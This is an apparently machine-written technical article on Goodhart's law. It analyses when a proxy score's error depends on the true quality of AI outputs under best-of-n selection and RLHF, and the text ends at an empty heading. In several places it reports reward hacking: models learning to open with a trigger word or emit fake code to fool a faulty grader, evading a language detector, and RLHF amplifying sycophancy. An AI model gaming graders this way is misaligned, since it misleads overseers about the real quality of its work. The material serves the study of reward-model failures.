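# Dependence between a proxy's error and the true value of AI outputs

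## Scores, true value and the argument from limited search

People who build or rely on AI systems can seldom measure directly how good an output is, so they use a proxy, such as a human rating, a prediction of how humans would rate, or a test. Every proxy is wrong about some outputs, so choosing outputs by their scores means choosing partly on the proxy's errors. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. How serious the problem is depends on how strongly people select on the score, how large the errors can get, and whether the errors are related to an output's true value.

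Suppose a tenant asks a language model whether her landlord can keep the deposit. The model writes ten answers, a rater scores each out of ten, and the tenant sees only the one with the highest score. She cares whether the advice is correct and whether she can act on it. One answer gets the law right but hedges and runs long. It deserves a 7 by her standard, and the rater gives it a 6. Another answer gets the law wrong, but it is brisk and cites a statute by number. It deserves a 3, but the rater gives it an 8. No other answer scores higher, so the tenant sees this one and acts on bad advice.

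An answer's true value, V, is the mark it deserves, and its proxy score, U, is the mark it gets. The error, E = U − V, is −1 for the hedged answer and +5 for the brisk one. Since U = V + E, an answer can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. V is an idealisation, because nobody in the example has a list of the deserved marks. If somebody did, the rater would be unnecessary.

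The procedure in the story is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the base distribution and keep the one with the highest score. The base distribution gives the probability of each output the model can produce before any selection or training on the score. In the story, n was ten, but even a smaller n can help. Hilton and Gao, in a 2022 post for OpenAI, reported on WebGPT, a model that answered questions after browsing the web. Best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for its answers, and best-of-64 beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over sixty-four attempts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, mention that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned the model on best-of-n winners, and that researchers treat best-of-n as a strong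 baseline when they study the benefits of extra computation at answering time.

### Reward models and RLHF

A person can't score ten answers to every question, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. People compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. It can then give any output a numerical score.

When a reward model is used, E has two parts. The reward model can mispredict people's judgments, and people can misjudge the output. Most of the quantitative work concerns the first part, and Hilton and Gao say they are setting the second aside. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a large reward model in place of human labellers, and they call the absence of the second part their main limitation. Labellers sometimes choose an output that only appears to do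 what they want. The paper's example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. More comparisons from the same people would not fix this if they keep misjudging in the same direction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself, whereas best-of-n does not. The model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a training step makes high-scoring outputs likelier next time, over many rounds. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base distribution. Beirami and colleagues write the objective as the expected score minus β times the drift. The optimal solution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, while a small β lets the score dominate, so that errors in the score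 matter a great deal. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on the method, warns that the reward is at best correlated with quality, while reinforcement learning optimises it very strongly.

"Limited search" means selecting among a few candidates, or training a model so that it stays close to the base distribution.

### How far best-of-n reaches

Say the scores on some prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average top score among n draws then lies

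n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. The exact integral, for the top score and every lower rank, is in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It has no simple closed form, but good approximations exist. A polynomial in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a comparison of numerical methods, yields 2.51 for a hundred draws. For a thousand, the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* yields 3.24.

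| Outputs drawn (n) | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean | Distance from the base distribution, log n − (n−1)/n, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The returns diminish quickly. Ten draws lift the top score by about one and a half standard deviations, and doubling that lift takes nearly six hundred draws. The lift can never exceed √(2 log n), which grows very slowly. The table gives the lift in standard deviations of the score and doesn't show how much of it is true value and how much is error.

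Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on the shape of their distribution. One such measure is the probability that the highest-scoring of n candidates outscores a single fresh draw. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so this probability is n/(n+1), or about 91% for ten candidates.

The table's last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the selected distribution from the base distribution. This is the average, over outputs from the selected distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each output. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, we can calculate the divergence by replacing each output with its rank in the base distribution, a number u between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while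 a single draw's rank has density 1. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the winner's density is log n − (n−1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had quoted as an equality, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the higher-scoring output certain, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. Long texts meet that condition because any one exact text is very improbable, so *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) treats the distance for language models as almost equal to the bound.

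Hilton and Gao used the formula to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. In the settings they had studied by 2022, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically got about 10 nats from the base distribution before the true objective began to fall. They calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to get that far. That figure is out of date as a description of what training can do, but it still shows how close to the base distribution ten or a hundred samples stay.

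Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Part of the reason is that training can alter a model's habits in ways that don't affect the score, and every such change adds KL. A small, well-aimed change, on the other hand, can shift behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A low KL figure for a trained model is therefore less reassuring than a low n in best-of-n.

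### The premises

The short reach of best-of-n suggests a reason for optimism about imperfect scores. As an argument it has three premises:

1. The system examines only a few candidates, or moves only a little way from the base distribution.
2. Outputs with enormous errors are rare in the base distribution.
3. Error is unrelated to true value.

If all three hold, a high score mostly signals real quality, and whatever error comes along with it stays modest.

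Premises 1 and 2 work together. Suppose that once in a million tries, the base model writes an output so strange that the reward model gives it an absurdly high score. Ten draws per question will include such an output for about one question in a hundred thousand, while a search through everything the model could write would find one every time. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* makes the same point starting from full optimization. Choosing the option with the highest estimated value means choosing the one with the most upward error, and a partly random choice among good options reduces the problem.

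Premise 3 has a different effect, which we can calculate in a simple case. Suppose true value and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and ½. The score is their sum, so its variance is 1 + ¼, and on average four fifths of a score's excess over the mean is value and one fifth is error. Best-of-10 raises the expected score by 1.72, of which 1.38 is true value and 0.34 is error. Best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.62, with 2.90 from value and 0.72 from error. If the rater is worse and its errors vary as much as true value does, the split is half and half, but best-of-10 still gains 1.09 in true value. In all these cases, the selected output is on average somewhat overrated but still much better than a random one.

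Several people have made parts of this argument. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) describe an objection to more pessimistic readings of Goodhart's law, and credit Eric Neyman with making it clear to them. If score and value are jointly normal and positively correlated, expected value increases linearly with the score. Selecting harder on the score therefore always raises expected value, though some of the effort is wasted.

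Another version of the argument appears in the comments on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, where the commenter davidad argued that filtering finished outputs is safer than reinforcement learning. In ordinary text, looking well reasoned is correlated with being coherent and consistent with other information. Davidad argued that filtering keeps that correlation, so an output that passes the filter is probably coherent and consistent too, whereas reinforcement learning puts pressure on the correlation until it breaks. Buck was unsure, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should end up at the base distribution reweighted towards what the overseer likes, and he saw no general reason why that would be worse than best-of-n. Erik Jenner pointed out that strong enough filtering can destroy correlations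 too, but thought it plausible that nobody would need to select that hard.

None of them believes that premise 3 is true of real ratings. The first step of davidad's own argument is that human feedback is systematically wrong, in that people approve of impressive-looking confabulation much more than of "I don't know". Jenner worried that the answers that seem simplest and easiest to follow might tend to be false, and that raters would prefer those answers because they feel surer when judging them. Thomas and Kwa assume independence to prove theorems, including one that selecting on a score with independent error does no harm on average, but they say the assumption fails in real life. They argue that more complicated plans probably vary more in how much good or harm they do and are also harder to evaluate, so the variation in value and the variation in error increase together. They allow for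 exceptions in the other direction, such as a formal proof, which can be excellent and easy to check. A reviewer commenting on their post objected more strongly that if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the reader's error will not behave like independent noise at all.

The usual classification of Goodhart failures doesn't settle the matter either. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds: regressional, where selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise; extremal, where selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds; causal, where someone's intervention changes that relationship; and adversarial, where an agent with other goals exploits the measure. The argument from limited search amounts to accepting the mildest form of regressional failure and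 relying on weak selection to avoid extremal failure. The tenant's brisk wrong answer fits neither kind, because it is an ordinary output and the proxy's error on it comes from the way it is wrong.

The discussion below is about premise 3. Premise 2 matters only where the two interact, as they do when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not solve the problem in that case. But an error doesn't have to be extreme for a wrong answer to score highest among a few draws. Suppose one in five of the model's answers about deposits is wrong but brisk and assured enough to score 8. Ten draws will then include at least one such answer 89% of the time. When they do, the tenant gets a wrong answer if all the correct ones score below 8, even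 though the first two premises both hold, since the search is short and no error is enormous.

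## What it means for a score's error to depend on quality

Premise 3 is that error is unrelated to true value, and "unrelated" can mean more than one thing. The strictest meaning is independence, under which the errors on outputs that deserve a 3 have the same distribution as the errors on outputs that deserve a 7, with the same average, spread and share of extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues need independence for the theorems in which heavy optimisation gives good results. They warn that weaker assumptions that look sufficient often are not.

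A score's error can depend on V in at least four ways. Its average can change with V, or its spread can. The error may depend on V only among extreme outputs. Or it can depend on a third feature, such as a confident tone, that is linked to V.

### Four kinds of dependence

The average score rises with V as long as the average error falls by less than one point for each point of value. Suppose answers that deserve a 3 get a 5 on average, while answers that deserve a 7 get a 7. Overrating the worse answers by two points shrinks the gap from four points to two, but the better answers still tend to score higher. The tenant's rater gave an 8 to an answer that deserved a 3 and a 6 to one that deserved a 7. If those marks were typical, the error would fall by six points while the value rose by four, so better answers would get lower scores on average.

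Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the case where value and error are jointly normal with mean zero. If value has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average error among outputs of value V is cV/a, and the average value among outputs that score above a high threshold m is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = ¼, as in the earlier calculation, the fraction (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) is 0.80 when c is zero, 0.71 when c is +¼ and 1.00 when c is −¼. High-scoring outputs therefore have a higher average value if the rater tends to underrate good outputs and overrate bad ones, and Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that negative covariance helps.

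Negative covariance between error and value raises the expected value of an output with a given high score, but it can also make high scores rarer. Best-of-n fixes the number of draws rather than the score, so in this normal model its expected result depends on the correlation between score and value. That correlation falls slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87, as the covariance c goes from zero to −¼.

A rater whose errors average zero at every level of quality can still mislead if the spread of her errors changes with quality. Suppose half of a model's answers deserve a 7 and always get a 7. The other half deserve a 4 and get either a 0 or an 8, at even odds. The average error is zero in both halves, so a check for bias alone would find nothing wrong, and the correlation between error and value is also zero. But every answer that scores 8 deserves a 4, and ten draws include at least one such answer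 94% of the time. Picking the top-scoring answer out of ten therefore yields an answer worth 4.2 on average, while a random pick would be worth 5.5.

Dependence confined to the extremes is harder to notice and, for a short search, less harmful. Suppose one output in a thousand deserves a 2 but scores 10, and the rater marks everything else correctly. A check of two hundred random outputs would find no error 82% of the time. Ten draws include at least one of these overrated outputs about 1% of the time, and a thousand draws do so 63% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes the same pattern in training. When a reward model is inaccurate only in its high-scoring region, results can look acceptable close to the base distribution and then collapse as training moves further away. This happens because RLHF weights each output by exp(score/β), which grows fastest where scores are highest.

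In the last kind of dependence, a third feature links the error to quality. Suppose right answers deserve a 6, wrong answers deserve a 4, and the rater adds four points for an assured tone. Given the tone, her error doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. On questions about well-known law, 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones are assured, so right answers average 9.2 and wrong ones 4.8. On obscure questions the proportions are reversed, because the model's answers hedge when they account for the complications and sound assured when they miss them. Right answers now average 6.8 and wrong ones 7.2. The rater adds the same four points for tone in both cases, so the score becomes misleading on obscure questions only because the link between tone and correctness has changed.

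Another such feature, besides tone, is sophistication, meaning how hard it is for the rater to find an output's faults, given the output's difficulty and how skillfully it is presented. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) formalizes the problem with a learned reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious component. The link between the two can shift between training and deployment, so dependence measured on one set of outputs may not hold for another.

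Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately produced this kind of dependence. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, using reinforcement learning in which a grading program marked each output right or wrong. They planted a fault in the program so that it accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code and put an arbitrary number in the output block. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, report accuracies of 85.6% with a sound grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

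The fault was the same in both runs except for the trigger word. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the outputs containing the trigger are when a perfect grader marks them. In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, the outcome depended mostly on this quantity and on how often the phrase appeared before training. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers died out and did little damage. These runs trained a model over many steps, so they don't measure what happens when somebody picks from ten drafts, but they do show that the effect of a grader's fault depends heavily on whether the feature that triggers it goes with right or wrong answers.

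### A rater who halves every mark

Suppose a rater gives every answer half the mark it deserves, so U = V/2. Her error, −V/2, is perfectly negatively correlated with V, but she still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n with her scores always picks the best candidate. RLHF with her scores also favors better answers, since the weight exp(score/β) becomes exp(V/(2β)), which is what perfect scores would give under a penalty twice as large. In the normal model above, this rater corresponds to c = −½, where the correlation between score and value reaches 1.

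So dependence alone does no harm. The score must still rise with V, and the rater who gave 0s and 8s shows that a rising average isn't enough. It is enough if, for every possible score, better outputs are at least as likely to score above it as worse ones. Picking the top score then can't lower expected true value, though the exact condition for best-of-n is weaker.

A rater who adds two points to every score makes the same error on every output. This doesn't change the ranking, and in RLHF the common factor exp(2/β) cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The error would matter, though, if someone compared her scores with another rater's or published every answer that scored above a 6.

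A proxy can overrate answers to some questions more than others without affecting which answer is chosen. Suppose answers to an easy question have true values of about 8 and scores of about 8, while answers to a hard question have true values of about 4 and scores of about 7. A researcher who pooled the two questions would find that error falls steeply as value rises. But best-of-n compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, and within each question the ranking may be perfect. The relationship between error and value therefore matters for best-of-n only among answers to the same question, and a pooled correlation can badly misstate it.

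### Right-or-wrong grading

Many scores are either a pass or a fail, such as those from unit tests or from checking an answer against a key. Let V be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and let U be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The error, U − V, is then 0 or +1 on a wrong output and 0 or −1 on a right one. On wrong outputs, the average error equals the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. On right outputs, it equals TPR − 1, where the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs that the grader accepts. FPR can't be negative and TPR − 1 can't be positive, so the two averages are equal only when both are zero. Every grader that makes mistakes therefore has errors that depend on V.

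Econometricians encountered this problem in survey data, where people misreport yes-or-no facts about themselves, such as whether they hold a qualification. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) calls the error in such a variable "necessarily nonclassical" because it is correlated with the truth. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) explains that this correlation arises because the truth determines which values the error can take. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) proves that the average error must also vary with the truth, unless there is no error at all.

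If premise 3 means literal independence, then, it is false of every imperfect pass-or-fail grader, including some very good ones. It needs restating, and the way to do that is to ask when a pass is evidence of correctness. Let p be the share of outputs that are right. The average of V is p, and the average of U is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. The product VU is 1 only when an output is both right and accepted, so its average is p·TPR. Then

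Cov(V, U) = p·TPR − p[p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR] = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR).

Unless the outputs are all correct or all wrong, p(1 − p) is positive, so the covariance has the same sign as TPR − FPR. A pass makes an output more likely to be correct only if the grader accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Suppose 60% of outputs are correct and the grader accepts 90% of those. With a false positive rate of 30%, 82% of the accepted outputs are correct. With a rate of 90%, 60% are correct, the same share as before grading, so a pass gives no information about correctness. With a rate of 95%, the share falls to 59%, so a pass makes an output slightly less likely to be correct.

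Youden's index (J) is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, or TPR − FPR. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled what happens when a language model trains on verdicts with fixed error rates in *Rate or Fate?*. In their equations, the share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and grows until wrong outputs dominate if J is negative. They then trained a model to write Python while artificially corrupting the verdicts, and the switch from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as the equations predict.

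With fixed error rates, Gupta and Joshi write the expected score of an output as FPR + J·V. This formula combines the generous rater and the rater who halves marks. FPR adds the same bonus to right and wrong outputs, and common training methods remove it by comparing each output with others on the same question. J shrinks the gap between the expected scores of right and wrong outputs, as halving did, but preserves their order if it is positive. Individual verdicts vary around the expected score by chance.

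By this measure, graders that make many errors can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi cite two graders on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.50. In one training experiment from the survey, the experimenters flipped a model's rewards on 40% of the questions, which puts J at 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although its J was 0.4. Two graders with the same J can also differ in usefulness. At J = 0.3, a coding model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

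All of this assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on V. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) calls such errors "non-differential". For a grader, premise 3 means in practice that TPR and FPR stay the same across every feature the search can select, such as tone, length, format or subject, and that TPR is higher than FPR.

The assumption can fail without showing in the averages. For example, a grader might accept 80% of right answers whatever their tone, 10% of wrong answers that sound plain, and 90% of wrong answers that sound confident. If half of the wrong answers sound confident, the grader's overall FPR is 50% and its J is +0.3, which looks usable. Among confident answers alone, J is −0.1. If the model changed so that all its answers sounded confident, the overall J would also fall to −0.1, even though the grader had stayed the same.

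Egashira and colleagues also distinguish random errors, whose rates stay constant, from systematic errors, which depend on the output and whose rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. In one of their runs, the grader accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every output passed and the model had little left to learn from. They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The new grader made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended with a worse result, apparently because the one-sided range pushed the model to overshoot or undershoot. Error rates can also fall, as they did for a grader that rejected correct answers written in English. Its false negative rate started near 1 but dropped quickly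 once one model had switched to Chinese and another had found a way to fool the language detector.

Those faults were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi collect several from ordinary graders. One judge, Llama-3-70B, had an average false positive rate of up to 80.6% when given only a stock opening phrase or a single symbol instead of a solution. Another grader, working without an answer key, correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Its false positive rate on the strong models was therefore 83%, so its true positive rate could be at most 17 points higher. The same grader wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

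*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that accept too many programs but still separate right ones from wrong ones overall. Training on these suites did not increase the share of reward that went to wrong programs, which is consistent with the theory's prediction for a positive J. But close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs were concentrated in particular tasks that inspecting the code could have identified in advance.

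### Whether the split is artificial

Defining a score's error as E = U − V, the score minus the true value, is a choice of notation, whereas assuming that the error is independent of the true value is a strong assumption. Thomas and Kwa raise an objection to their own model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which is that splitting the score this way can look contrived. Perhaps the world just contains a score and a true value for each output, and the difference between them isn't worth singling out. The tenant's rater certainly didn't work out the deserved mark and then add five points. The distinction between notation and assumption comes from the reply to a commenter on the post, who argued that additive and independent errors come from small disturbances to a complex system, and that strong optimisation isn't a small disturbance.

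The reply seems right. Any two numbers on the same scale have a difference, so the split can't be false, but it is uninformative until we assume something about E. Whether some of those assumptions hold depends on the units. For the rater who halves every mark, the error is perfectly correlated with V, but doubling the marks removes it entirely. More generally, if score and value are jointly normal and positively correlated, multiplying U by Var(V)/Cov(V, U) makes the error independent of V. In the earlier example with c = −¼, this factor is 4/3, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.58.

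If the average error rises or falls steadily with quality, the cause may therefore be just a badly chosen scale. Multiplying the scores by a constant would fix that, but it can't even out an error that varies widely for mediocre answers and is absent for good ones, or correct a rater who errs only at the top of the range. It also can't correct the rater who rewards an assured tone. A factor that suited the questions about well-known law would not suit the obscure ones, where right answers score lower on average than wrong ones and would still do so after multiplication by any positive factor.

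It also matters whether the error is independent of the score or of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi define the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy when they set up their model, and the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy when they state their results. The two discrepancies differ only in sign, but independence would naturally mean independence from the measure in the first definition and from the goal in the second. If the error is independent of the score, outputs with high scores are no more overrated than outputs with low ones, and a selected output is as good as its score suggests, apart from a constant. Premise 3 instead makes the error independent of true value. Unless the error is constant, it must then be positively correlated with the score, which is why the selected outputs in the earlier normal examples were overrated.

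## When choosing among a few candidates lowers true quality

A selected output can be overrated and still be better than a random draw, as in the earlier examples with independent error. Selection lowers quality only if the selected output has a lower true value, on average, than a random draw. An exact formula gives the difference between these averages.

### The change in average value

Take a single prompt, and replace each output's score U with its rank F(U), the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the calculation of the KL divergence, so best-of-n multiplies an output's base probability by n·F(U)ⁿ⁻¹. The average value of the winner is therefore the average of V·n·F(U)ⁿ⁻¹ over the base distribution. The multipliers themselves average 1, because the new probabilities must also sum to one. Subtracting the base average of V then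 leaves the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance:

change in average V = n · Cov(V, F(U)ⁿ⁻¹)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded quantity, assuming that no two candidates tie for the top score. They track agreement with a user's false belief. In their experiments, a reward model's average preference for or against such agreement predicted whether best-of-n made it more or less common. The same proof works for V. When ties are broken at random, each tied output gets the average multiplier over the ranks that the tie covers.

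The multipliers show that winners come mostly from a narrow band of high scores. For n = 10, the multiplier is 10 at the very top, 1 at rank 0.77 and only 0.02 at the median. Half of all winners come from the top 7% of scores. Even with 10 candidates, selection improves quality only if the outputs near the top of the ranking are good.

When n = 2, the winner's value is the average of the two values, plus half the gap between them if the rater picked the better output, or minus half the gap if she picked the worse one. Suppose she picks the better output in 70% of pairs, with an average gap of one point, and the worse output in the other 30%, with an average gap of three points. Compared with picking at random, her choices change the average value by ½(0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3) = −0.1. They lower it even though most are correct, because the gaps are larger when she is wrong. A reward model's accuracy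 on pairs would not show this loss, because it counts all pairs equally.

Best-of-n selection can lower true value at larger n even when it does no harm at n = 2. One earlier rater correctly gave half of the answers a 7. The other half deserved a 4, but she gave each of them either a 0 or an 8. Best-of-2 with her scores leaves the average true value at 5.5, the same as a random pick, but best-of-3 lowers it to 5.2. Yet her scores have a correlation of +0.47 with true value, which many people would take to mean the scores are usable.

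### Why independent error does no harm

The formula guarantees that selection can't lower average true value when the error is independent of true value. Among base outputs with the same error e, the score is V + e, so F(V + e)ⁿ⁻¹ never falls as V rises. Its covariance with V within that group therefore can't be negative. For any two outputs drawn independently from the group, the difference in their values times the difference in their multipliers is never negative, and the average of this product is twice the covariance.

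The full covariance is the average of these within-group covariances plus the covariance between each group's average value and its average of F(U)ⁿ⁻¹. If error is independent of value, all the groups have the same average value, so the second term is zero. The within-group covariances aren't negative, so best-of-n with independent error can't lower average V.

The proof works for every n and doesn't depend on the shape of the error's distribution, so it holds for heavy-tailed errors too, as long as V has a finite average. The same steps show that selection can't lower the probability that an answer deserves at least a 6, or any other mark. The proof doesn't give the size of the gain, which can be close to zero when errors are much larger than the differences in quality. It also concerns averages over many draws, so in a particular draw the selected answer may well be worse than one of the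 rejected ones.

The within-group covariances stay non-negative even when error and value are dependent, so any loss in true quality must come from the between-group term. That term is negative when groups with worse outputs tend to rank higher. Even with two candidates (n = 2), it can be large enough to make the total covariance negative, in which case choosing the higher-ranked candidate lowers true quality on average.

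The proof also works under a weaker assumption, that average value is the same at every level of error. Assuming instead that average error is the same at every level of value is not enough. The rater who gave 0s and 8s meets that second condition, but average value still varies with her error: the answers she scores without error are all worth 7, and those with an error of +4 are all worth 4.

Since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, the guarantee also holds whenever some increasing rescaling of the scores would make the error independent. This covers the rater who halves every mark. It doesn't cover imperfect pass-or-fail graders, whose errors always depend on the truth, but we can calculate their effect directly. Suppose again that 60% of outputs are correct and that the grader accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If ties are broken at random, the winner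 is correct 74% of the time at n = 2 and 82% of the time at n = 10. Increasing n further can't raise this above 82%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, because the grader doesn't rank the outputs it accepts. For the same reason, a bad grader can do only limited harm. If it still accepts 90% of the correct outputs but also accepts 95% of the wrong ones, the winner is correct about 59% of the time at every n from 2 upwards, about one point worse than with no selection.

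Training that stays close to the base distribution follows a similar formula. Shapira and colleagues show that the ideal RLHF solution changes the average of the tracked quantity by its covariance with exp(U/β), divided by the average of exp(U/β). When β is large, this is roughly Cov(V, U)/β. The argument for independent error still applies if the average of exp(U/β) is finite, which best-of-n doesn't require. The best-of-n formula is exact, but real training only approximates the ideal RLHF solution.

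When a proxy's error depends on the true value, best-of-3 and training can give different results with the same scores. For the rater of 0s and 8s, Cov(V, U) is positive, so very light training raises the average value. With β = 10, the ideal solution raises it from 5.5 to 5.67, although best-of-3 lowers it. With β = 1, the ideal solution also lowers it, to 5.27.

### When value and error are jointly normal

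In the normal case, the average value of outputs with a given score lies on a straight line with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Best-of-n raises the expected score by SD(U) times mₙ, where SD is the standard deviation and mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, 0.56 for two and 1.54 for ten. Multiplying the slope by this rise gives

change in average V = Cov(V, U)/SD(U) · mₙ

Suppose value has a standard deviation of 1 and error has a standard deviation of 2. The result then depends on the correlation between them.

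| Correlation between value and error | Change at n = 2 | Change at n = 10 | Change at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.43 | +1.16 | +1.90 |
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.69 | +1.12 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.89 |

In the last row, best-of-10 picks an output whose score is 2.18 above average but whose value is 0.54 below average, so someone who looked only at the scores would see a large improvement.

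In this model, the effect of selection on true quality has the same sign for every number of candidates, n. If choosing among ten candidates lowers true quality, choosing among two also lowers it, though by less, so the best policy is to take the first output without scoring any.

In this model, harm requires strong dependence between error and value. Cov(V, U) equals Var(V) + Cov(V, E), so it is negative only if Cov(V, E) is below −Var(V). This means error must fall by more than one point, on average, for each additional point of value. The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so error must also vary more than value does.

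That condition is easier to meet than it may sound, because the relevant spread is among answers to the same prompt from the same model. Ten answers to the tenant's question may be about equally good but differ a good deal in tone, length and layout. The correlation between value and error must be below −SD(V)/SD(E), which is −0.5 in the table but only −0.2 if the errors have five times the spread of the values. When the candidates are that similar in value, though, a bad choice among them also loses little value. In the normal model, the loss is never more than mₙ standard deviations of value.

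### A group of wrong answers at the top

The normal model spreads the dependence evenly over all outputs, but it may often be concentrated in one kind of answer, such as brisk, confident answers that get the law wrong. Suppose wrong answers of this kind make up a share p of the base distribution and always score higher than all other answers. One of them is chosen whenever the n draws include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

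Suppose each overrated answer is worth −2 and the rater ranks all the other answers perfectly. Suppose also that the values of those other answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The next table shows the change in average value relative to a random draw.

| n | Overrated answer wins, p = 0.1 | Change in average V, p = 0.1 | Overrated answer wins, p = 0.001 | Change in average V, p = 0.001 |
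|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | +0.28 | 0.2% | +0.56 |
| 5 | 41% | +0.07 | 0.5% | +1.15 |
| 10 | 65% | −0.57 | 1% | +1.51 |
| 20 | 88% | −1.33 | 2% | +1.79 |
| 100 | almost 100% | −1.80 | 10% | +2.08 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −1.80 | 63% | −0.07 |

With p = 0.001, the argument from limited search works well. Choosing among ten or a hundred candidates brings a large gain, and overrated answers dominate only in a search far longer than most people would run. With p = 0.1, the best n is 2, and selection does net harm once n reaches 6. The same rater makes equally large mistakes in both cases, but with p = 0.1 the model more often writes the kind of answer she overrates.

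A short search is safe when p = 0.001 but not when p = 0.1, so the usual view that trouble starts far from the base distribution fits only the first case. An overrated answer just has to outscore the other candidates, so it doesn't need a score in the far tail of the distribution. If the others score at most 7.9, a wrong answer that scores 8.0 is chosen just as surely as one that scores a million.

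Selecting from a few candidates can lower quality, and selecting from many can restore it. Suppose the best 1% of answers are excellent and score highest, while the next 10% by score are wrong. The highest-scoring of n answers comes from the wrong group with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.89ⁿ. This probability rises from 19% for two answers to 59% for ten and 72% for twenty, then falls to 37% for a hundred and 5% for three hundred.

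### Four shapes of curve

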